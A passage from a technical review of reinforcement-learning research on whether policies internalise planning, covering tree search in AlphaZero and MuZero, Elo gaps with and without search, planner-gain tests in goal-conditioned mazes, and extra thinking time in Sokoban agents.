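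The model also wrote its own plans in this comparison. The original model reached 57.8% with plans written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Thangarajah and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned model did with such plans. They also did not train a copy on execution alone, or on an equal amount of other text, so some of the 11-point improvement without a plan may come from practice on similar problems. They say that training instilled "implicit planning", by which they mean working habits, such as how to divide up a task and when to stop exploring and start editing. The model could acquire those habits without learning to compare possible courses of action before choosing one.

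## Adding tree search to game-playing policies

Programs such as AlphaZero are an unusual test case because their designers train the policy to imitate the program's own planner, Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates many lines of play from the current position and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. If the search is switched off after training, the policy has to choose moves alone, and the drop in strength shows how much of the search's benefit it has not learned.

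### How the search works

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes the board as input and outputs a probability for every move, known as the prior, and a value that predicts the winner. The search builds a tree of future positions by repeating three steps:

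1. Selection. Start from the current position and keep following the move with the highest score until the line reaches a position outside the tree. A move's score is Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P is its prior, n is the number of those simulations, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant.
2. Expansion. Add the new position to the tree and run the network on it once, which gives its value and the priors of its moves.
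3. Backup. Return along the line, add one to each move's count, and update each average with the new value.

After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training games it can instead pick moves at random in proportion to their visits, for variety.

Suppose a position has two moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0.50, while B has 20 visits and an average of 0.60. With c = 1.25, both bonuses are about 0.12, so A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.72, and the next simulation selects B. The bonuses shrink as visits accumulate, so priors guide the early simulations and values matter more later.

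*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) extended this search to video games with MuZero, which uses a learned model instead of the rules.

### Training the policy on visit counts

AlphaGo Zero adjusts its network after self-play to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first part compares the predicted winner v with the actual winner z. In the second part, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gave it. This part is smallest when the two agree, so the network learns to produce in one pass what took the search 1,600 simulations. The visit counts usually favour stronger moves than the network's own output, in line with the improvement that lookahead guarantees when values are exact. The next search then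 starts from better priors.

The scoring formula shows where this process leads. A move with a higher score than the others attracts simulations, which lower its bonus, so over a long search the scores even out at some common level Z. Setting Q(a) + cP(a)√N/n(a) equal to Z gives each move's share of the visits:

n(a)/N = λP(a)/(Z − Q(a)), where λ = c/√N.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets these shares as an approximate compromise between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the prior. The prior has less influence with more simulations, because λ falls.

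In the two-move example, assume the values stay at 0.50 and 0.60 and each search runs about 156 simulations, so λ is 0.1. The first search gives B 45% of the visits. If the network learns the visit shares from each search exactly, B's prior rises from 0.20 to 0.45 after the first round, and the next three searches give B 67%, 82% and 90%. After two rounds of training, the raw policy prefers B and search no longer changes its choice. With 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero uses, B would get about 69% in the first round.

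The probabilities themselves stop changing only when they equal the visit shares. By the formula, Z − Q(a) must then equal λ for every move that the policy still plays, so all those moves must have the same value. The policy then has nothing left to learn from the search, but it could still be poor, because the values may be wrong and the search may never try a move with a prior near 0, which gets almost no bonus. AlphaZero-style programs add random noise to the priors at the current position to reduce the risk of missing such moves.

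In hard games, training ends well before the policy matches the search. A single network has to fit the search's choices in every position that might arise, and each improvement to the network also strengthens the search it is trained to match.

### What an Elo gap means

Researchers usually rate game players on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score, with a draw counted as half a win, is

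1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 rating points corresponds to an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that adding a constant to every rating changes none of these predictions. Dividing the raw policy's rating by the rating with search is therefore meaningless, so the planner gain in rating points replaces the retained fraction.

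Silver and colleagues rated a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, both with search and as a raw network that played its most probable move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives newer ratings for a chess engine trained with limited computing power. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the Elo formula to each rating gap.

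| Program | Search per move | Raw policy | With search | Gain | Raw policy's expected score against the version with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 1.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 3.7% |
| 2026 self-play chess engine | 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 0.01% |

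Only the AlphaZero and Leela rows share a scale. AlphaGo Zero's gap implies that the raw network would win about one game in 211,000 against the version with search. That rate is impractical to measure directly, so the estimate depends on results against players of intermediate strength. The raw network was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion.

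The size of a gap also depends on the opponents. Against other programs on Lichess, a chess website, Leela's rating was 2,224 without search and 2,620 with it, a gain of 396 points instead of 566.

How the raw policy picks moves can matter even more. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) rated a Leela policy network at 2,268 when it always played its most probable move and at 1,367 when it sampled moves from its probabilities. A researcher who compared the sampling version with a search that plays its most visited move would wrongly attribute the loss of about 900 rating points from sampling to a lack of planning.

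### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to imitate a planner directly. Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each of 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, and the networks learned to predict its evaluations. The largest network has 270 million parameters and plays the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a rating of 2,299 in the tournament, against 2,711 for the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. Almost every game soon reaches positions absent from the training data, so the network cannot be playing from memory.

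On Lichess, the same network had a rating of 2,895 against humans but 2,299 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign in lost positions where programs keep playing, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, but the result shows that a large gap can remain even after very extensive imitation of a planner.

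*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest Leela figures. They trained a 191-million-parameter network on self-play games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. The raw policy is rated 2,374 on a scale anchored to the 2,299 rating of Ruoss and colleagues' network. With one-step lookahead, where the program evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best, the rating rises to 2,466. The first 92 points of improvement therefore need no deep search. Monroe and colleagues did not rate the full engine on this scale, but the older Leela network reached 2,858 with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament.

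*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from the policy rated 2,374 and trains it further without relying only on imitating search. Four versions of the method changed its rating by −0.5 to +16.6 points, whereas search adds hundreds of points to such networks.

### Which uses of search matter in MuZero

Ratings of finished programs do not show whether search helped more during training or during play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of search in MuZero: computing the targets that the policy imitates, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions at test time.

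The eight tasks included two Atari games, Hero and Ms. Pacman, and Minipacman, a small maze game with generated layouts. The others were Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), 9 × 9 Go, and three control tasks, Cheetah, Humanoid and Acrobot (a double pendulum that the agent has to balance upright). The scores below are medians across tasks, scaled so that an untrained policy scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

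| Variant | Lookahead for targets | Search chooses training actions | Search chooses test actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full search | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One step | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Yes | Yes | 100 |

The last two variants have the same training and differ only at test time, so comparing them gives a planner gain of 9.7 points and a retained fraction of about 0.90. The other comparisons, between policies with different training, show that search contributes most through training, by supplying better targets and leading the agent to more useful experience. The median does not reflect two exceptions, Acrobot and Go, where search at test time was crucial.

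Training did not need deep search in most tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the raw policy still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) trained MuZero on recorded Atari games. Learning to predict five steps ahead greatly improved performance, even when the agent used only one-step predictions to choose its actions.

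Hamrick and colleagues did not test an agent that used search only at test time, but they did give trained agents a different search, one that tries moves in arbitrary order and ignores the priors. Performance dropped sharply, even when the search used the true simulator instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, yet picking the action with the highest value did much worse than following the raw policy. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the value estimates are unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes. A search added after training therefore depends heavily on what the network has already learned.

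### Absorbed search or a bad model?

Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that search at test time made little difference to MuZero's scores across 57 Atari games. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, and the raw policy did well without search. They took this as a sign that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". In Go, by contrast, MuZero kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long as those in training.

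They also suggest that the difference may arise because the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. Searching with an inaccurate model adds little, even when the policy still has much to learn. Hamrick and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. Across tasks, 25 or more simulations with the simulator beat the ordinary MuZero by a median of only about 2 points, so model errors do not seem to be the main reason for the small gains. The test is not conclusive, because the search still used learned values. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but in that game the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

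The benefit of search also depends on how familiar the test is to the agent. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the true simulator helped more when the agent had trained on few mazes, although performance levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. A policy that has learned to do well without search in familiar situations can therefore still need it in new ones.

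### Why a gap does not rule out planning

A policy can plan internally and still gain a lot from an added planner, as with the policy that searches a faulty internal map. In games, the added search may look further ahead than the policy does, consider more moves, or catch its mistakes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports look-ahead inside a Leela policy network, yet search adds hundreds of rating points to networks of this kind.

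Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the raw policy gets the first move wrong, although an intermediate layer has the right move and the network's internal look-ahead still works. When they ran the search from Leela's training procedure, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles.

In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value output before any search was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the policy's choice. Comparing those two values would have been enough to correct the policy. Much of the search's advantage on these puzzles therefore comes from using information that was present in the network but not reflected in its policy output.

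The gap also changes with the search budget, even when the policy stays the same. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, raising the budget from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per move added 137 points, which widened the gap for the same raw policy from 1,456 to 1,593 points. More search can also reduce performance. In the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, MuZero scored a median of 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations than at its usual setting, possibly because errors in its model built up over long simulations.

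The measured gap also depends on the rule for choosing which moves to explore. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) ran the same networks with several search rules in chess and 9 × 9 Go, and one combination of rule and value estimate played best at every search budget.

### Replacing search with training

More training can make up for less search. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, a board game in which each of two players tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards of various sizes, then tested saved versions on the 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the test-time computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, down to a tree of a single position.

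At that rate, replacing a 64-position search with a single position would take about 34 times as much training. If the rate also held in chess, which Jones did not test, replacing a 100,000-position search would take about 18,000 times as much. Jones was at first surprised that the exchange was so even, because improving play seems to take much less computation at test time than in training. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions it may face.

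Performance at Hex on a small board also has an upper limit. Jones's best agents matched a program that plays perfectly, and no search can improve on perfect play. The gap between a policy's performance with and without search can therefore close because the game is easy enough for the policy to master, whether or not it computes plans.

Network size may account for part of the gap in harder games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) measured how AlphaZero's strength grows with network size and training in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same relationship holds in Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. A larger network might have learned more of what search adds, but it would have made each simulation slower.

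Results from Monroe and colleagues suggest that search can still partly substitute for a better network in current chess engines. Their new network's raw policy is 278 rating points stronger than that of an older Leela network of about the same size. With search, the new network's advantage is only 105 to 112 points, so search appears to make up for much of the older network's weakness. The two comparisons used different opponents and openings, and about half of the games with search were draws, which tends to shrink rating differences. The drop of about 170 points in the new network's advantage is therefore only a rough estimate of how much less it depends on search.

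## How random policies, weak policies and poor planners mislead the test

A policy that picks its moves at random gets a perfect score for planning invariance. In the maze experiment by Myers and colleagues, the random policy gained nothing from waypoints, yet it rarely reached distant goals and missed even some of the easiest ones. A planner gain of zero can therefore mean that the policy doesn't need the planner, that it can't use the planner, or that the planner gives no useful guidance.

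### Policies that ignore their goal

Any other policy that ignores its goal input, such as one that always turns left, also has a planner gain of zero, because it performs the same whether the planner's waypoints are good or bad.

Such a policy can even have a high success rate if the step limit is high. Suppose an agent starts at state 0 on the line of ten states from the earlier example and steps left or right at random until it reaches state 9. With a limit of 20 steps, about twice the shortest route, it succeeds in about 7% of attempts. With a limit of 500 steps, it succeeds in more than 99%. A researcher who used the longer limit would see a high success rate on a distant goal and no benefit from planning, and might conclude that the agent plans ahead.

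Trained networks rarely ignore their goals completely, but some respond to them only weakly. Zhou, Dong and Kao found this weak response in networks trained on distant goals. Waypoints have less effect on such a network, so its planner gain can be small even if the network often goes the wrong way.

### Policies that fail on short hops

A policy can also try to reach its goal but lack the skill to get there. Opryshko and colleagues report several such cases from their tests of graph search. In giant mazes, after training on recordings of short trips, the results of the single-policy agent GCIQL depended heavily on the body it controlled:

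| Body | Success without search | Success with search |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Ant | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Humanoid | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The humanoid's retained fraction is 1, the same as for a policy that doesn't need a planner. Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to the humanoid's policy being unreliable even at short range. That is plausible, since a humanoid is much harder to control than a point, but the short-range measurements they cite come from the ant.

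The same search greatly improved HIQL with the humanoid in the same maze, so the recorded states must have contained usable routes. However, the search uses each agent's own value function, so GCIQL and HIQL had slightly different planners. A better comparison would give both agents waypoints based on straight-line distances. These also worked well for HIQL, but Opryshko and colleagues do not report testing them with GCIQL.

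Short-range failures matter so much because they compound over a route. Suppose a route has ten hops, and the policy completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. Its success rate with a perfect planner is then p¹⁰, which is 82% for p = 0.98, 35% for p = 0.9 and 0.1% for p = 0.5. A policy that reaches half of all nearby goals is far from random, but on this route it would gain almost nothing from the planner. Real agents can do somewhat better if they get a second try at a missed waypoint.

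When success is zero in both conditions, the retained fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. This happened with GCIQL in humanoid control from camera images.

### Planners with no useful waypoints

A planner can also fail to help because it has no good intermediate states to give the policy. Opryshko and colleagues added their graph search to GCIQL and tested it on four OGBench tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves objects or solves puzzles. The success rate rose from 50% to 52% on one task and from 12% to 13% on another, and stayed at 4% and 10% on the other two.

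In the mazes, the recorded states formed a continuous band between the start and the goal, as measured by predicted distance. In the robot-arm tasks, they clustered far from both, because the test goals were unlike most of the recordings. With no states in between, the search returns the goal itself, and every policy is invariant under a planner that returns the goal. The robot-arm results therefore provide almost no information about whether GCIQL plans well on those tasks.

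The gap may come from the value function as well as the data. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that the search currently classifies some reachable recorded states as too far away, and that better value learning could correct this.

To predict when the search can help, they propose a number that requires no test runs, the largest hop ratio:

ρ = (longest predicted hop on the planned route) / (predicted distance from start to goal).

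The hops include the one from the start to the first waypoint and the one from the last waypoint to the goal. If a planner divides a 30-step trip into hops of 8, 10, 7 and 5 steps, ρ is 10/30, or 0.33. If the route is a single hop, ρ is 1. They report these values for GCIQL:

| Task | Hop ratio ρ | Planner gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 0.041 | 98.0 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0.080 | 32.7 |
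| Humanoid, giant maze | 0.112 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 0.140 | 6.2 |
| Ant, medium maze | 0.207 | 23.5 |
| Point, medium maze | 0.217 | 25.8 |
| Robot arm, everyday scene | 0.458 | 2 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 0.470 | 0 |
| Robot arm, 4 × 6 puzzle | 0.620 | 0 |

The ratios range from 0.04 to 0.22 in the mazes and from 0.46 to 0.62 in the robot-arm tasks. Opryshko and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.4, which they chose after seeing the results. No task in the table falls between 0.22 and 0.45, so the right threshold could be anywhere in that gap.

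A high ratio is a good reason to distrust a null result, because the policy still had to cover a large part of the trip in one hop. A low ratio shows only that the planner found a chain of short hops. The policy may still gain nothing from them, either because it can't complete them, as with the humanoid in the giant maze at a ratio of 0.112, or because it already takes good routes.

Errors in the value function also distort the ratio. On the line of ten states, the learned distance stopped at 3, so state 9 appeared to be only 3 steps from state 0. A route of one-step hops would then have a ratio of 1/3 instead of the correct 1/9.

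The quality of the waypoints can greatly change the test result for the same policy. In another experiment with HIQL and the humanoid in the giant maze, Opryshko and colleagues used a simpler planner that linked each recorded state to its k nearest neighbours by straight-line distance. The policy alone succeeded in 3.2% of attempts. With k = 10, the planner raised this to 59.4%. With k = 2, the graph was so fragmented that no attempt had a route from start to goal, and success stayed at 3.2%. With k = 50, the graph contained false shortcuts, and success was again 3.2%. The retained fraction was therefore 0.05 with k = 10, but 1 with k = 2 and k = 50.

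### Lookahead can rescue a random policy

Lookahead planners can improve even a random policy, which has no goal input and no skill, because they choose the actions themselves. With a random policy, one-step lookahead compares the values of taking each possible action and then acting randomly.

These values are often good enough to produce optimal behaviour. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated them exactly for 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of games, and 33 small grid worlds. Some had tens of millions of states. In 104 of the 155, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy was optimal.

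They also trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5 million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments, and acting greedily on the random policy's values was also optimal in 80 of these. In the 60 environments that PPO did not solve, acting greedily was optimal in only 24. One-step lookahead can therefore turn a random policy into an optimal one in many of the environments that PPO solves.

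He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that this always works in one class of problems. Their theorem requires that nothing is random except the policy, that the choices form a tree, so the agent can never return to an earlier state, and that the only reward is a fixed amount for a correct ending. The value of an action is then proportional to the probability that random choices afterwards lead to a correct ending. The argument is short:

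1. If a correct ending is still reachable, at least one action leads towards it, and random choices after that action have some chance of success. Its value is therefore above zero.
2. The action with the highest value must also have a value above zero, so a correct ending is still reachable after the agent takes it.
3. The same holds at every later step, and the tree has a limited depth, so the agent arrives at a correct ending.

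He and colleagues illustrate this with strings of three letters chosen from A, B, C and D. Only ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA earn a reward, so a random policy succeeds in 4 of 64 cases, or about 6% of the time. After A, a random continuation has a 1 in 4 chance of success if the next letter is C and no chance otherwise, so a greedy agent picks C and then D. The planner raises success from 6% to 100%, even though its values come from a random policy.

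Greedy choices can fail when rewards differ in size. Suppose going left earns 3 whatever the agent does next, while going right leads to four options, one worth 10 and the others worth nothing. Under a random policy, right is worth 2.5 on average, so one-step lookahead goes left, but two-step lookahead finds the 10. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a few steps of lookahead were enough in nearly all of their environments.

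Randomness in the environment weakens the result but does not eliminate it. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) modified the same 155 environments so that each move had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

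In practice, a planner usually has to estimate these values from simulations, and then it can miss the improvement. The effective horizon measures how much simulation it needs. Suppose the planner tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m random simulations. If there are A actions to choose from, and m is the smallest number that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

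H = k + log_A m,

for whichever k makes this number smallest. With four actions, one step of lookahead and 64 simulations per action, H = 1 + 3 = 4. A planner that has to choose T actions in a row then simulates T² × A^H steps in total, or 640,000 for T = 50.

The effective horizon can be very long when rewards are rare. Suppose only one sequence of 20 moves earns a reward, with four possible moves each time. After the correct first move, random play completes the sequence about once in 275 billion tries. The correct move would still have the highest exact value, but a planner with 1,000 simulations per move would almost certainly get only zero returns. The random policy would then appear to gain nothing from lookahead, just as it gains nothing from waypoints.

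Strong policies can also gain from lookahead. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) added simulated games to backgammon programs that ranged from a random player to TD-Gammon, an extremely strong neural network. The simulations substantially reduced every program's error rate, in some cases by a factor of five or more. A large relative gain from lookahead therefore doesn't show that the original policy was poor, and its size is a bad guide to how much foresight the policy already had.

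### Planners that make a good policy worse

A planner can also lower a policy's success rate, as graph search did for QRL in the medium ant maze. The retained fraction is then above 1, most likely because the planner produced a bad route or a waypoint that the policy handles poorly. A fraction above 1 does not mean that the policy is more than invariant.

A sensible-looking change to a planner can make it much less successful. Opryshko and colleagues let their search calculate a new route whenever the agent strayed too far from its waypoint. With HIQL and the humanoid in the giant maze, this happened in 98% of attempts, and success fell from 78% to 33%. They suggest that the agent went back and forth between routes. The policy alone succeeded in about 4% of attempts, so the change cut the measured planner gain from about 74 percentage points to about 29.

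A planner may also aim at the wrong target. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, tested this with a controller that finds the recorded situation most similar to its current image and goal, then replays the next five actions from that recording. The comparison has the same form, although the controller is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The controller succeeded in 83.0% of attempts, averaged over four simulated tasks.

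Liu and colleagues then added a planner. It took candidate actions from eight similar recordings, predicted the result of each with a learned model, and chose the action whose predicted result was closest to the final goal. Average success fell to 67.0%. On a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, success fell from 51.6% to 25.8%. When the planner instead compared its predictions with a nearby image on a recorded route, average success was 83.8%. The planner gain was therefore −16.0 points with the final goal as the target and +0.8 points with the nearby image, although the prediction model was the same.

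The difference was clearer when the agent started from a slightly disturbed position, where the recorded actions fit less well. The controller alone succeeded in 65.6% of attempts. Planning toward the final goal lowered this to 57.7%, while planning toward a nearby image raised it to 72.3%. Planning could therefore improve the original controller, but a test that planned only toward the final goal would not have shown this.

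Liu and colleagues also prove that a planner of this kind can get stuck even if its predictions are perfect. In their example, the agent moves along the curve y = x² from the left side to a goal at (2, 4). If it starts at (−1, 1), it is about 4.24 units from the goal in a straight line. Five actions can take it no further than x = −0.375, where it is about 4.53 units from the goal because the curve first dips away. Every forward move increases the distance, so the planner keeps the agent still at this step and every later one. Successive waypoints along the curve lead the agent to the goal.

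More computation does not necessarily make a planner better. In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) varied how many times a planner revised its plan at one point in the block-pushing task. The planner used a learned model to predict how close each plan would come to the goal. The agent succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 revisions, 8 cases with 8 revisions and 7 cases with 12 revisions.

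In one case, the agent succeeded with a plan that had been revised 4 times and had a predicted cost of 19.7. After 8 or 12 revisions, the model predicted a lower cost of 10.3, but the agent failed in the simulator. The study is small, and both of the lost successes came from one of its eight scenes. It also varied a planner's effort rather than adding a planner to a finished policy. Still, it shows that predicted cost is not a safe measure of a planner's quality.

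Harm and help can also cancel out. If waypoints rescue 15 of 100 attempts and spoil 15 others, the planner gain is zero even though the planner changed the outcome of 30 attempts. In a separate comparison of two planners on 16 scenes, Chen found that one solved 8 and the other 7, but only the first solved four of the scenes and only the second solved three others. Researchers can detect this by running the policy with and without the planner on the same start-goal pairs and counting rescued and spoiled attempts separately.

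### Controls for the test

The following table shows that the planner gain alone provides little information. The success rates are invented, and the last two columns follow from the first two.

| Policy (invented data) | Distant goals, without planner | Distant goals, with planner | Near goals | Planner gain | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
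| Weak | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Locally good | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Invariant and competent | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The random and weak policies look slightly more invariant than the competent one if we judge only by planner gain or retained fraction. We can use the gain to identify only the locally good policy, which can make short trips but cannot combine them.

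The competent policy reaches 98% of nearby goals, while the random and weak policies reach 10% and 15%. Nearby goals should cover the whole environment and be about as far away as the planner's waypoints, since a policy may be reliable over 5 steps but not over 20. The success rate on nearby goals can also be used to estimate how many distant goals a policy would reach with a perfect planner. If a typical route has ten independent hops, a policy with a rate of 0.98 should reach about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. This matches the competent policy's result, so its remaining failures are probably due to missed hops and not to bad routes. For the weak policy, the same calculation gives a number close to zero, so its few successes must be mostly luck.

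A random policy with the same step limit shows how many goals an agent reaches by accident. The weak policy does no better than the random one on distant goals. The difference between success rates of 0.04 and 0.05 is too small to detect reliably with 1,000 attempts per policy. If the random policy does well, the step limit is too high or the goals are too easy, and a high success rate no longer suggests foresight.

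**Sensitivity to the goal.** The near-goal rates of 0.10 and 0.15 do not show whether the weak policy uses its goal input. A researcher can test this by keeping the agent in the same state, changing the goal, and checking whether its action changes, as Swaminathan and colleagues did with a control point away from the route. Another test is to supply deliberately wrong waypoints. They should sharply reduce the success of a competent policy that follows its goal input, but they make no difference to a policy that ignores it. A researcher who can only observe where the agent ends up can set one place as the goal and count how often the agent reaches another. If it reaches the second place just as often as when that place is its goal, it is not using the goal.

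**The planner should be known to help another policy.** In the table, the planner raises the locally good policy from 0.02 to 0.80, so its waypoints are useful in this environment and the competent policy's small gain is informative. The comparison requires the same planner, settings, start-goal pairs and step limit for both policies. Ideally, the planner's distances also come from an independent source, such as a map. If the planner has never helped any policy on the task, as with graph search in the robot-arm tests, a gain near zero could mean either that the policy is good or that the planner is useless.

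## Behavioural signs of planning without an added planner

Researchers can look for behaviour that planning would produce, which avoids the problems of adding a poor planner. For example, a policy that plans should choose better moves when it has more time to compute, and it should change course as soon as it learns that a reward has moved. Policies that don't plan can learn to do the same, so the strength of the evidence depends on which other explanations a test can rule out.

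### Sokoban and the DRC

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled room. It cannot pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it placed on a target. It lost 1 for each box it moved off a target and 0.01 for every step. It had 120 steps to finish each level.

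They also made a harder "medium" set by training a small network, wiping its memory at every step, and keeping only new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. An agent that solves these levels needs more than the rules this network learned, but it might just have learned better rules.

Their main agent, the DRC, consists of D recurrent layers that run N times before each move. The layers are ConvLSTMs, which store their memory as a grid that matches the board and update each position from its neighbours. If i is the encoded picture of the board and s is the memory, the update for N = 3 is

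s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i).

DRC(3,3) runs its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Its memory carries over to the next move, which lets the network continue an earlier computation.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels. An agent with a built-in module for simulating the future solved 84%, and a network designed to mimic a planning algorithm solved 56%. But a large ResNet, an ordinary network without memory, solved 96%, so high success on these levels is weak evidence of planning.

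### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues then made trained agents wait for up to 10 steps at the start of each level by replacing their actions with ones that did nothing. The board stayed the same, so the network got more rounds of computation but no new information. They tested five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and performance improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not arranged as a grid, did not improve.

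A policy that depends only on the current observation cannot benefit from waiting, because the observation doesn't change. The result therefore rules out pure reflexes, but planning isn't the only remaining explanation. The network's memory is empty at the start of a level and may need several rounds to build up a description of the board. Information also spreads mainly between neighbouring squares, so a box in one corner may take time to affect decisions about another corner. Either process could improve the first moves without the network comparing plans.

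Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar effect. Six waiting steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit fell slightly after 16 steps. Waiting helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest of the solution, the agent put that box on a target about four steps too early, and six waiting steps prevented the mistake.

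This pattern suggests that the extra rounds help the network avoid taking an immediate reward that would prevent it from solving the level. It does not show that the network searches in a conventional way. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between the benefit of waiting and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

The benefit from extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve more medium levels without waiting. A small benefit can therefore mean that the agent already had enough time.

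### Idle cycles

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent often gave itself extra time. It walked in a cycle and returned to exactly the same situation, although every step cost 0.1 in their version of the game. Three experiments suggest that these cycles serve as time to compute:

- When the agent had to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with waiting steps, the agent afterwards followed the same path in at least 60% of cases.
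- When they added a "do nothing" action with a smaller penalty than moving, the agent used it for more of its cycle steps, while the total number of cycle steps stayed the same.

The rewards can explain why training would favour this behaviour. A six-step cycle incurs 0.6 in step penalties, so it increases the expected return if it raises the chance of earning the 10-point completion bonus by more than 6 percentage points. The threshold is even lower if failing the level would mean many more step penalties.

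Some cycles may be indecision. In a simple level with one box and two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned back and went left, gaining nothing from the six extra steps. Counting every cycle as deliberation would therefore overestimate how much useful computation the agent was doing.

### Generalisation and learning from little data

Guez and colleagues proposed two further signs of planning: success in new situations and learning from little data. Learning the rules of a puzzle can take fewer examples than learning the right move for every position.

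When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a gap of 6.5 percentage points between its success rates on those levels and on new ones. The gap was 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1). When agents trained with four boxes were tested on levels with seven, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1), compared with 34% in earlier work on the agent with the simulation module.

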